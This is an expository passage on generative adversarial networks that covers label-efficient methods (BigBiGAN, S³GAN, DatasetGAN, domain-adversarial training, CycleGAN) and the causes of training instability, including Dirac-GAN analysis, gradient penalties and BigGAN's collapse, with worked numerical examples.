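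Donahue and Simonyan trained BigBiGAN on ImageNet without labels, froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features. The best version was 61.3% accurate. When both used the same encoder architecture and type of feature, BigBiGAN reached 60.8% and a network trained to predict how far an image had been rotated reached 55.4%. The linear classifier used all of ImageNet's labels, so these figures measure the quality of the features, not a saving in labels.

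A better generator gave better features, the reverse of what Dai and colleagues found for the K + 1 classifier. In a smaller version of the system, cutting the generator to two thirds of its capacity lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 47.5%, and cutting it to one third lowered accuracy to 43.6% and made training unstable. The two findings are compatible because the K + 1 classifier uses generated images as examples of what to reject, whereas BigBiGAN's encoder learns to recover what the generator has produced, so it learns less that is useful from a poor generator.

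Encoders trained without a generator have since outperformed this approach. They are self-supervised, meaning that they learn from tasks whose answers come from the data. *Diffusion Models and Semi-Supervised Learners Benefit Mutually with Few Labels* (You, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses one called Masked Siamese Networks, which learns to describe a partly hidden image in the same way as another altered copy of it. The paper lists the encoder's ImageNet accuracy as 56.2% with one label per category and 72.4% with five. The second figure, reached with 5,000 labels in total, is eleven points higher than BigBiGAN's with 1.28 million. The newer networks also have a different architecture, so the training task does not explain the whole gap. Discriminator features are still used in smaller specialities such as sound classification.

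### Generating images by category from few labels

Labels also help a GAN produce better images. In a conditional GAN, the generator receives a category along with its random numbers, and the discriminator checks both that the image looks real and that it fits the category. This splits one very hard task into many easier ones. BigGAN, the leading system of this kind in 2019, needed a label for every training image.

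Lucic, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *High-Fidelity Image Generation With Fewer Labels*, replaced most of those labels with guesses:

1. They trained a classifier on ImageNet with two tasks at once. For every image it predicted whether the image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which requires no human label. For the small labelled share it also predicted the category.
2. The classifier then assigned a category to every training image.
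3. They trained a BigGAN on the guessed categories as if they were correct.

This method is called S²GAN. Another version, S³GAN, also trains the discriminator to predict image rotations during adversarial training. S³GAN matched the fully labelled BigGAN with 10% of the labels, about 128,000, and outperformed it with 20%.

| Method | Share of ImageNet labels | FID at 128 × 128 pixels (lower is better) |
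|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 100% | 8.4 |
| S³GAN | 20% | 7.7 |
| S²GAN | 20% | 8.4 |
| S²GAN | 10% | 9.0 |
| S²GAN | 5% | 11.0 |
| S³GAN | 2.5% | 13.6 |
| BigGAN with the same label on every image | none | 25.3 |

The classifier's guesses were often wrong, with an accuracy of only 50% when it had 5% of the labels, 63% with 10% and 71% with 20%. A GAN trained on these guesses could still score well because FID compares the generated images as a whole with the real ones, so it does not penalise a picture of a king penguin produced under the label "ostrich". Lucic and colleagues looked at samples from several categories and saw no mixing between them. This is reassuring, but inspecting samples does not measure how often mixing occurs.

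They had also expected that passing on the classifier's full probabilities would work better than its single best guess, since the probabilities carry more information. Single guesses worked better at every share of labels. With 5% of the labels, the FID was 11.0 with single guesses and 15.6 with probabilities. They suspected that the way their discriminator takes in labels was the cause, but had no evidence for this.

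The 25.3 in the row without labels is the median of three runs, one of which collapsed, and the mean was 71.7. Adding rotation prediction, a task that needs no labels, to the discriminator lowered the mean to 23.6 and nearly removed the spread between runs, which made the outcome of a run much easier to predict. The result was still worse than the labelled system's. BigBiGAN, also without labels, reached 21.6 after a million training steps.

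Diffusion models also benefit from labels. You et al. cite one whose FID on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels was 10.94 when trained with labels and 26.21 without. Their method resembles S²GAN's. A classifier predicts the category of every image, and a diffusion model trains on the predictions. With one label per category, 1,000 in all, the FID was 4.59 at the resolution in the table, compared with 7.7 for S³GAN with 20% of the labels. At 256 by 256 pixels, two labels per category gave an FID of 2.52, close to the 2.29 of the same diffusion model trained with every label.

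You et al. changed both the classifier and the generator, so we cannot tell from their result how much of the improvement came from giving up adversarial training. The better classifier must account for some of it, because one label per category would have been of little use to the classifier of 2019. Their method keeps the order of steps from the GAN work, in which a separate network fills in the labels before the generator trains.

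### Making labelled data with a trained generator

Labelling an image with a category takes less work than segmenting it, which requires a person to outline every part of an object. For *DatasetGAN* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2021), one experienced annotator outlined the parts of 16 faces, down to the wrinkles, and each face took about 19 minutes. Outlining 10,000 faces this way would take more than 3,200 hours.

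The images were generated by StyleGAN, a GAN whose generator builds a picture through a series of layers. Each layer's activations are still available once the picture is finished. Zhang and colleagues enlarged these activations to the size of the picture and stacked them, so that every pixel had its own list of 5,056 numbers describing how the generator had produced it. Ten small classifiers then learned to predict the annotator's label for a pixel from that pixel's list, and their majority vote decided the final label. A face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about a million labelled pixels, which helps explain why so few faces were enough.

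After that, the process needs no annotator. StyleGAN produces a new picture, and the small classifiers label its pixels to make a training example. Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 examples for each kind of object, used them to train an ordinary segmentation network, and tested it on real photographs. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the true outline of a part overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over all the parts.

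On cars with 12 labelled parts, DatasetGAN scored 45.6% using 16 annotated images. A semi-supervised method scored 28.7% using the same 16 images and the unlabelled photographs on which StyleGAN had trained, or 34.8% when its 16 labelled images came from the same dataset as the test. With 25 annotated images, DatasetGAN scored about the same as a network trained on 2,600 labelled photographs.

DatasetGAN compares less favourably with full supervision on other tests. On a simpler version with five car parts, DatasetGAN with 25 annotations scored 57.7% and the fully supervised network 59.4%. DatasetGAN scored higher, 55.7% against 54.3%, on photographs from a dataset that neither had trained on. When the task was to mark particular points on a bird's body, DatasetGAN placed 60.6% of the points correctly at the most lenient of three thresholds, and the supervised network placed 77.5%. Birds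 were also the hardest to annotate, because StyleGAN drew their legs blurred or not at all. An annotator cannot label parts that the generator fails to draw, and the trained network did badly on legs.

StyleGAN sometimes produced bad images, and Zhang and colleagues found the discriminator's score unreliable for detecting them. Instead, they measured how much the ten small classifiers' predictions differed for each image and discarded the tenth of images with the largest differences. This raised the car score from 44.6% to 45.6%.

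People had to do more than make the 16 annotations. They also had to define the list of parts and choose which images to annotate. A hand-picked set of 19 annotated cars scored 46.7%, and a random set of the same size scored 44.4%. The researchers also needed labelled photographs to decide which version of the trained network to keep, and the segmentation network had been trained on ImageNet before it was trained on generated pictures.

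A later study by You and colleagues (2023) did something similar with diffusion models and whole-image labels. They trained a diffusion model on guessed categories, used it to generate new labelled images, and retrained the classifier with these added. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 59.0% with one label per category, and by 2.0 points with five. The generated data helped a strong classifier, but much less than DatasetGAN had helped with segmentation.

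### Carrying labels over to a new collection

Sometimes there is plenty of labelled data, but it differs from the data that needs classifying. A company may have labelled film reviews but want to classify book reviews, or have perfectly labelled computer-drawn street scenes but want to recognise real streets. Researchers call the labelled collection the source domain and the unlabelled one the target domain.

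The domain-adversarial network, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe in detail, has a discriminator but no generator of images. Its three parts are a feature extractor, which turns an example into a list of numbers, a label predictor, which reads the category from that list, and a domain classifier, which guesses from the same list whether the example came from the source or the target. Training concerns the quantity

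E = L_label − λ · L_domain

where L_label is the label predictor's loss on source examples, L_domain is the domain classifier's loss on all examples, and λ sets the balance. The feature extractor and the label predictor train to lower E. The domain classifier trains to raise it, which means lowering its own loss. If it ends up guessing, the features no longer reveal the domain, and a label predictor that works on the source has some chance of working on the target.

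A small device called the gradient reversal layer, introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), makes this work in ordinary software. It sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. On the way forward it passes the features through unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. (The 2015 version of the layer multiplies by −1 and applies λ to the loss.)

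Suppose the features consist of a single number, f, and the domain classifier computes the probability of "target" as 1 / (1 + exp(−2f)). A target example with f = 1 gets a probability of 0.88. The slope of the domain loss with respect to f is −2 × (1 − 0.88), or −0.24, so ordinary training would raise f and make the example easier to recognise as a target. The reversal layer flips the sign of this slope, so the extractor lowers f instead. For source examples it raises f, which brings the two groups closer together.

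Ganin and colleagues based the method on a theorem that limits the error on the target. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it reads

target error ≤ source error + divergence between the domains + β

The divergence depends on how well a classifier can separate the two domains. A common estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the domain classifier's error rate, so it is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it guesses at random. β is the lowest combined error a single classifier could have on both domains. Training reduces the first two terms, but measuring β requires labels from the target domain.

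β matters because features can match for the wrong reason. Imagine that half the reviews in each domain are positive, and that the extractor gives positive book reviews the features of negative film reviews and the other way round. The domain classifier can only guess and the source error is zero, yet every prediction about books is wrong. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports a related criticism, that a single domain discriminator aligns the two collections as wholes and ignores the groups inside them. One response was to use several domain classifiers, attached at different depths of the network.

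One demonstration used points on a plane. The source was two interlocking crescents of 150 labelled points each, and the target was 300 unlabelled points from the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source correctly but made mistakes on the target. A domain-adversarial network with the same number of hidden units classified every point in both sets correctly. This is an easy case, since a modest rotation leaves most points nearest to their own crescent. Ganin and colleagues also reported the best results of their time on standard image and review benchmarks.

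Training can also be unstable here. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, notes that one unusual example can send a very large reversed gradient into the extractor, and that capping the gradient prevents this. Training a discriminator on features remains in use, for instance in the 2026 segmentation method.

### Translating between unmatched collections

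CycleGAN changes the images themselves. Earlier systems that turned one kind of picture into another learned from matched pairs, such as the same valley photographed in summer and in winter. For many tasks, such as turning horses into zebras, no such pairs exist. CycleGAN, introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017), needed only a set of horse pictures and a separate set of zebra pictures.

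A generator G turns pictures from one pile, X, into pictures that should belong to the other pile, Y, and a second generator, F, goes from Y to X. Each generator has its own discriminator. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (2024) writes the adversarial loss for G, L_GAN(G, D_Y), as the original GAN objective V, with pictures y from Y as the real data and pictures x from X replacing the random numbers.

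This loss only requires G's output to look like a zebra picture. It would be satisfied if G turned each horse into some unrelated zebra on a different field. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which requires that a picture translated there and back should return to where it began:

L_cyc(G, F) = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. If a picture has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and comes back as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it adds 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the loss. The full objective is

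L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ · L_cyc(G, F)

The discriminators train to raise it and the generators to lower it. A low cycle loss shows that F can undo what G did, but not that G changed the picture correctly. If G mirrored every picture while adding stripes, and F mirrored it back while removing them, the cycle loss would be zero. G's output can also contain information about the original that a viewer won't notice.

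CycleGAN reduces the need for new labels when combined with a labelled collection. For example, it can translate labelled computer-drawn streets into realistic pictures that keep their original labels. Zhang and colleagues list several projects that trained on data translated this way, but they also point out that a large labelled collection must already exist. If the translation moves or removes an object, the original label becomes wrong.

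CycleGAN was still in use in 2025. *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) applies it to images without matched pairs, and the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) traces several later translation methods to the cycle loss. Diffusion models are now an alternative for image translation, and You et al. (2023) list image editing among the uses of these models.

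### Few labels are not few data

All these methods save labels, but most of them still need a great many examples.

| Method | Labels that people supplied | Examples used in training |
|---|---|---|
| S³GAN, level with BigGAN | about 128,000 | 1.28 million photographs |
| Diffusion model of You and colleagues | 1,000 | 1.28 million photographs |
| DatasetGAN for birds | 30 annotated images | 48,000 photographs |
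| BigBiGAN's encoder | none until the final classifier | 1.28 million photographs |

Lucic and colleagues trained a BigGAN on only the labelled 10% or 20% of ImageNet, without the unlabelled images. All the labels were correct, and even the smaller set had more than 100,000 images. Training collapsed in all three runs at both sizes, after 60,000 to 120,000 steps. When they added the other images back with guessed labels, training was stable for 250,000 steps.

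"Unlabelled" data has also usually been sorted beforehand. The StyleGAN models behind DatasetGAN each trained on a collection of one kind of thing, such as cars or cats. CycleGAN requires pictures sorted into groups, and a picture's group is a label, though one that takes little effort to assign. For one experiment, Radford and colleagues searched the web for people's names, downloaded 3 million pictures and ran a face detector over them to obtain about 350,000 faces. They labelled none of these by hand, but searching by name and running the detector helped select pictures of faces, which a labeller would otherwise have had to do.

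These methods therefore suit problems where examples are plentiful and expert time is scarce, such as when a hospital has a million unread scans. They don't suit a hospital with only 200 scans of a rare disease, even if a specialist has labelled every one, because a discriminator that sees so few images can memorise them.

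## Training that circles instead of settling

The methods described so far reduce the need for labels only if their adversarial training works, and several of the runs above collapsed or gave very different results from one start to the next. Part of the reason is that every update to one network in a GAN changes the other's loss function, whereas an ordinary network has a single loss function that stays the same throughout training. The two networks can therefore keep changing without getting closer to an equilibrium, which researchers call non-convergence.

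### Why one loss settles and a game may not

Gradient descent on a single loss, such as x²/2, moves steadily towards the minimum, which here is at x = 0. The slope at any point is x, so a gradient step of size 0.1 replaces x with x − 0.1x, or 0.9x. Starting from 1, x falls to about 0.00003 after 100 steps. Gradient descent can't circle here because each step, if small enough, lowers the loss, and returning to an earlier point would mean raising it again.

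Now take a game with the value xy. One player chooses x to make the value small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is (0, 0), because when either number is 0, changing the other makes no difference. The slope of xy is y in the direction of x, and x in the direction of y. With a step of 0.1, the updates are

x ← x − 0.1y

y ← y + 0.1x

If both players move at once from (1, 0), they reach (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.2). Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 0.1², so the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, or about half a percent. This compounds to a factor of about 1.6 after 100 steps and 145 after 1,000. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

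Each step is at right angles to the line between the players' current position and the equilibrium. Infinitely small steps would trace a perfect circle, but real steps are straight lines, so they carry the players outward. A smaller step reduces this drift but doesn't reverse it. With a step of 0.01, the players need 10,000 steps to cover what 1,000 steps covered before, and they end at a distance of 1.65 from the equilibrium. Rosca (2023) studies this gap between real training steps and their continuous ideal in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, and treats it as a source of instability in two-player games generally.

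Taking turns also helps, because the players no longer drift away from the equilibrium, though they still never reach it. If the second player responds to the x that the first has just chosen, their distance from the equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03 forever.

### A GAN with two parameters

The game xy may look too artificial to say much about neural networks. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, therefore built a real GAN small enough to analyse completely, the Dirac-GAN. Every real example in it is the number 0. The generator always produces a single number, θ. The discriminator gives an example x the score ψx, where ψ is its only parameter, and 1 / (1 + exp(−ψx)) is its estimate of the probability that x is artificial. The original GAN objective then becomes

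L(θ, ψ) = log[1 / (1 + exp(−ψθ))] + log 0.5

The second term is constant because the real example, 0, gets a score of 0 whatever ψ is. The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score.

A gradient step of size h lowers θ by h·s·ψ and raises ψ by h·s·θ, where s = 1 / (1 + exp(ψθ)). These are the updates of the xy game multiplied by s, which is positive and so changes their speed but not their direction. Mescheder and colleagues proved that θ² + ψ² stays constant when the steps are infinitely small, so the two parameters move around a circle.

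Suppose training starts with θ = 1 and a flat discriminator. The discriminator learns that positive numbers are artificial, so its slope rises and pushes θ down toward 0. When θ reaches 0, the slope has reached 1, its steepest value on this circle. The generator now produces perfect data, but the slope pushes θ past 0 into the negative numbers. The discriminator then flattens and tilts the other way, and the same thing happens in reverse.

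Stability analysis gives the same result. Near an equilibrium, a small displacement changes approximately as if a fixed matrix were acting on it. For infinitely small steps, the displacement shrinks if the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts, grows if they have positive real parts, and rotates if they have imaginary parts. Gradient descent on a single loss has a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvalues are always real, so it has no rotation. The eigenvalues of the Dirac-GAN are +i/2 and −i/2, which have no real part, so the displacement rotates without shrinking or growing.

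The underlying problem is that nothing brings the discriminator's slope, ψ, back to zero once the generator is right. If θ = 0, the real and artificial examples are the same number, and both get a score of 0 whatever ψ is. The discriminator's loss then doesn't depend on ψ, so its gradient is zero and the slope doesn't change. But any nonzero slope moves the generator away from 0.

Mescheder and colleagues argue that image GANs can have the same problem. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, like a thin sheet in a large room. The discriminator's score can rise steeply in a direction that leads off the sheet without affecting the score of any real photograph. Earlier work had shown that if the data spread through the whole room, training that starts near an equilibrium does settle, under some technical conditions. If the data lie very close to the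 sheet but not exactly on it, training may settle only with impractically small steps.

Adjusting the schedule of updates doesn't stop the circling. In the Dirac-GAN, extra discriminator steps only make the rotation faster, or cause divergence if the steps are too large. The 2017 paper that introduced FID proved convergence when the two networks have different learning rates, but its proof assumes that the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator changes. The Dirac-GAN has no best discriminator unless θ = 0, because a steeper slope always separates the two numbers better. Mescheder and colleagues tried different learning rates on it and found no improvement.

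### Penalising a steep discriminator

If the slope is the problem, one can charge the discriminator for having one. A zero-centred gradient penalty does this, and Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simple versions:

R₁ = (γ/2) × E over real examples of ‖∇D(x)‖²

R₂ = (γ/2) × E over generated examples of ‖∇D(x)‖²

The gradient ∇D(x) lists the slopes of the discriminator's score, which show how the score responds to a slight change in each pixel of x. The penalty is smallest when all the slopes are zero, and γ sets the penalty's weight. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both versions of the penalty reduce to γψ²/2.

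In the xy game, the corresponding penalty with a weight of 1 makes the second player maximise xy − y²/2. The update for x stays the same, and the update for y becomes

y ← y + 0.1(x − y)

From (1, 0), simultaneous updates now give (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.19). At first this hardly differs from the game without a penalty, and the distance grows slightly. But over a full turn, the second player's move toward 0 outweighs this growth, and the distance shrinks by about 5% per step on average (a factor of √0.91). After 100 steps it is below 0.01.

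The weight matters. These rates come from the eigenvalues of the two updates with a step of 0.1.

| Penalty weight | Long-run change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | grows by 0.5% |
| 0.1 | none |
| 1 | shrinks by 4.6% |
| 2 | shrinks by 10% |
| 10 | shrinks by 1% |

A weak penalty does not overcome the drift from the step size. A very strong one holds y so close to 0 that x barely gets a signal, which slows progress. The best penalty weight is in between, at the point where the rotation disappears.

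Whether training settles also depends on the slope that the penalty targets. The Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score, and a popular version penalises slopes that differ from 1. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that this penalty still encourages a slope when the generator already matches the real data, so the generator keeps moving.

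Mescheder and colleagues summarised which methods settle if training starts close enough to an equilibrium.

| Method | Data spread through the whole space | Data that may lie on a thin sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | yes | no |
| Wasserstein GAN | no | no |
| Wasserstein GAN with a penalty on slopes other than 1 | no | no |
| DRAGAN (a similar penalty, applied near the real data) | yes | no |
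| Noise added to real and generated examples | yes | yes |
| Consensus optimisation (an update rule from the same group) | yes | yes |
| An earlier zero-centred penalty with extra weighting terms | yes | yes |
| R₁ alone | yes | yes |
| R₂ alone | yes | yes |

A "no" means that the method can fail to settle, not that every run fails. The authors acknowledge that the Wasserstein GAN with a penalty had worked well in practice. For that method, they also assume the usual fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. It might settle if the discriminator were trained to its optimum before each generator update.

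A "yes" is also limited, because the proof covers only training that begins in some neighbourhood of an equilibrium. A real run begins with random parameters, and nobody knows how large the neighbourhood is or how to get into it. The steps must also be small enough, but the proof gives no figure. Like the 2014 proof, it assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that averages are taken over the true distribution.

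The first of these gaps matters in practice. Huang and colleagues trained small GANs on images made of stacked digits with R₁ alone, which should work according to the theory, but training diverged early. Trying R₁ weights from 0.1 to 100 did not help. R₁ acts only on real images, and generated images look nothing like them at the start of training, so the discriminator's slope on generated images could explode. Adding R₂ made training stable.

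Some evidence suggests that the remedy also works at scale. Mescheder and colleagues report that GANs without a penalty soon failed on ImageNet and on large pictures of faces, while GANs with R₁ trained stably on both. Because no available score could reliably detect non-convergence in image GANs, they also tested the penalties on simple two-dimensional data, where they could measure convergence directly. The penalties did only slightly better there than no penalty.

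### How much results vary

Researchers proposed many new losses in the years after 2014, often claiming better stability. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven GAN variants on four image datasets, using the same network architecture for all but one. For each variant and dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then trained with the best combination 50 times, starting from different random parameters each time. The experiments took the equivalent of almost seven years on a single graphics processor.

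The following table gives the average FID for five of the variants, with the spread over those repeated runs.

| Variant | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimax loss | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Original with a stronger generator gradient | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Least-squares loss | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
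| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |

With good settings, most variants gave fairly similar results from one training run to the next. The exception was the least-squares loss on CIFAR-10, where the spread was more than half the average. These figures make the variants look better than they are, because Lucic and colleagues left out extreme outliers and scored each run at its best point.

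The choice of settings mattered much more. All the variants were extremely sensitive to it, none was clearly more stable than the rest, and the settings their inventors recommended were often poor. The ranking also changed with the data. The Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty was the best of the seven on faces and the worst on digits. A "bad" variant with a large budget for trying settings could beat a "good" one with a small one, so a published record may reflect a longer search more than a better method.

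Lucic and colleagues concluded that no variant consistently outperformed the one in the second row, which dates from 2014. In their table, however, the plain Wasserstein GAN had a lower (better) average on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 on digits, but settings that worked for it on one dataset transferred less well to others. In a follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), Kurach, Lucic and colleagues still described GAN training as notoriously difficult and dependent on many "tricks".

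### The late collapse of BigGAN

The networks in that comparison were small. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced BigGAN in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* and found that settings that were stable at a small scale became unstable at a large one. Their runs improved for a long time and then suddenly collapsed. The table shows when this happened on ImageNet. For collapsed runs, the FID comes from a copy of the generator saved just before the collapse.

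| Setting | Training steps before collapse | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 256 images per batch | none within 1,000,000 | 18.65 |
| 1,024 images per batch | none within 1,000,000 | 14.88 |
| 2,048 images per batch | 732,000 | 12.39 |
| The same with wider layers | 295,000 ± 18,000 | 9.54 ± 0.62 |
| The same with all other improvements | 165,000 ± 13,000 | 8.51 ± 0.32 |

At 2,048 images per batch, most of the changes that improved the images also made the collapse happen earlier. The last two rows are averages over eight random starts, and the spread in the time of collapse is less than a tenth of the average, so an unlucky start doesn't explain the collapse. Someone who had watched one such run collapse could have guessed quite well when the next would, but no theory gave the time in advance.

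Brock and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking how strongly each layer could amplify its input. In a few of the generator's layers, this amplification grew steadily during training and exploded when training collapsed. Training still collapsed when they capped this growth, which suggests that the explosion was mainly a symptom. They then applied the R₁ penalty to the discriminator. The recommended weight of 10 prevented the collapse, but the Inception score fell by 45%. At a weight of 1, the lowest that prevented collapse, the score fell by 20%.

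The BigGAN researchers decided to accept the collapse and stop each run before it happened. This worked because the generator was already very good by then. BigGAN's published scores therefore come from a point in training that the researchers had to choose by measuring the output, not from a state where training had settled. They scored each generator using a running average of its parameters over many steps. Averaging suits a system that circles because, in the xy game with turns, the average position over a full orbit is close to the equilibrium.

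More data seemed to help. Trained on 292 million labelled photographs, over 200 times as many as ImageNet contains, the same networks stayed stable for several hundred thousand steps without heavy penalties.

### A simpler recipe in 2025

In January 2025, Huang and colleagues argued that GANs had an outdated reputation for being hard to train. Their baseline, R3GAN, combines R₁ and R₂ with a relativistic loss, which depends on the difference between the scores of a generated image and a real one:

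E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))], where f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t))

The generator is trained to lower this quantity and the discriminator to raise it. Comparing images in pairs helps the generator cover all of the data, but it doesn't stop the circling. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss can fail to settle without a gradient penalty. They also proved that with the R₁ or R₂ penalty, training settles if it starts close enough to equilibrium, under much the same assumptions as before.

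They then removed the many special features of StyleGAN2, a leading image GAN. On faces at 256 by 256 pixels, this raised the FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss brought it down to 11.65, and replacing the old layers with modern ones brought it to 7.05. Most of the improvement therefore came from the architecture. They credit the loss with making training stable enough to change the architecture, which is plausible, but they didn't test the modern layers with the old loss.

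With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels it scored 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of a diffusion model that runs its network 79 times per image. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

The recipe is simpler than its predecessors, but training often fails when it violates any of three conditions listed in the paper: a loss with a suitable gradient penalty, a low learning rate without momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next), and networks without normalisation layers.

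### The one-step generators of 2026

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) later applied adversarial training to larger images. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, they trained CAT, a generator with 960 million parameters, on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The generator produces intermediate pictures at several stages, and the discriminator scores each at its own resolution. The researchers found that this separate scoring could push the stages toward different pictures, so they added a loss that keeps the intermediate pictures close to the final one. The added loss improved the FID of a small version from 5.43 to 4.06.

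| System | Network runs per image | FID on ImageNet at 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| The same group's GAN of 2025 | 1 | 2.18 |
| Best one-step diffusion or flow model in the comparison | 1 | 1.72 |
| CAT | 1 | 1.56 |
| Best many-step diffusion model in the comparison | 500 | 1.13 |

CAT's training applies both R₁ and R₂ at every step, and its FID was still improving when training ended after 150,000 steps. That is encouraging, but with 512 images per batch, CAT had processed only about 77 million images by then, while the best BigGAN setting had processed about 340 million before it collapsed.

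Text-to-image generation has been harder. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) turned the diffusion model SDXL into a generator that needs only one step per image, by copying SDXL's parameters into the new generator and then training it with a single adversarial loss. Starting from a working model probably avoids much of the difficulty of getting near an equilibrium. The new generator had an FID of 11.03 on 10,000 captions, compared with 19.29 for SDXL, although the two had nearly equal scores on measures that predict human preference.

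Training was still fragile in ways that Dirac-GAN theory does not cover. When Li and colleagues used an ordinary Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, as the trainable part of the discriminator, training collapsed. Training worked once they limited how sharply the output of each part of that network could change with its input. Even then, the FID improved quickly at first, then began to oscillate and slowly got worse.

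Li and colleagues traced the oscillation to a component that randomly mixes image features before the discriminator sees them. Researchers usually draw this mixture once and keep it. Over time the two networks adapted to that mixture, and when Li and colleagues swapped in a new one, the discriminator could no longer tell real images from generated ones. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps stabilised training and lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Applying R₁ separately to each of the discriminator's many outputs lowered it to 11.03. Two standard remedies for discriminator overfitting had almost no effect.

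Li and colleagues say that redrawing the mixture improves the balance between the networks but does not settle it. One sign is that giving the discriminator a larger pretrained image encoder worsened the FID from 12.08 to 16.33, although a better encoder should make a better discriminator. They also evaluated a copy of the model every 500 steps and published the scores of the best one, so choosing when to stop is still part of the method, as it was for BigGAN.

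Instability is thus a much smaller obstacle than in 2018, at least for a team that follows a known recipe on familiar data. The circling near an equilibrium has a clear explanation and a remedy that adds little computation, and all three recent systems use some form of that remedy. But no proof covers a whole training run from a random start, and a new architecture can bring back oscillation or collapse. It is also hard to say how often runs fail today, because the main score tables for R3GAN, CAT and ROAD give one figure per system, with no spread over random starts. Finding out would require a comparison like the one with 50 repeated runs.

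## Discriminators that become too strong or memorise the data

Training can also fail if the discriminator separates real from generated images so confidently that the generator gets almost no signal, which researchers call a vanishing gradient. If the training set is small, the discriminator may instead memorise the real images. Its scores then depend on whether an image was in the training set rather than whether it looks real.

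### The original loss and its replacement

A discriminator turns its raw score, the logit a, into a probability, D = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)). In the original game the generator lowers log(1 − D), which equals −log(1 + exp(a)) and has slope −D with respect to a. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.01 of being real, the gradient at the logit therefore has size 0.01. Backpropagation scales that image's contribution to the generator's gradient by this number, so the least convincing images produce the weakest corrections.

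The problem is worst early in training, when generated images look nothing like real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D instead. Its loss is then −log D, which has a slope of −(1 − D), so the gradient for the same image has size 0.99. Researchers call this the non-saturating loss because it stays steep where the original loss flattens out.

| Probability that the discriminator gives a generated image | Gradient size, original loss | Gradient size, non-saturating loss |
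|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

For a single image, both losses push the logit up and differ only in strength. Over a batch, the original loss gives the most weight to images that already pass as real, while the non-saturating loss gives the most weight to those that fail. The non-saturating loss, which gives the generator a stronger gradient, beat the original loss in the comparison by Lucic and colleagues.

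The gradient at the logit reaches the generator through the discriminator's layers, which determine how the logit responds to each pixel. If those responses are close to zero or mostly noise, the generator can't learn which changes would improve the image, even when the gradient at the logit is large.

### Why a perfect discriminator usually exists

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) argued that this is the normal situation for images. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, but a generator might make it from only 100 random inputs. The generator's images then fill at most a 100-dimensional surface in a 12,288-dimensional space, no matter how it transforms those inputs. Real photographs also seem to lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

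Two such surfaces almost never coincide. Two curves drawn on a sheet of paper may cross at a few points, but they are unlikely to share a whole stretch, and a tiny random nudge would separate them if they did. A discriminator can therefore return 1 on the surface of real images and 0 on the surface of generated ones, and be wrong only where the two cross. The probability that an image falls there is zero. The discriminator's output is constant around almost every generated image, so its slope there is zero.

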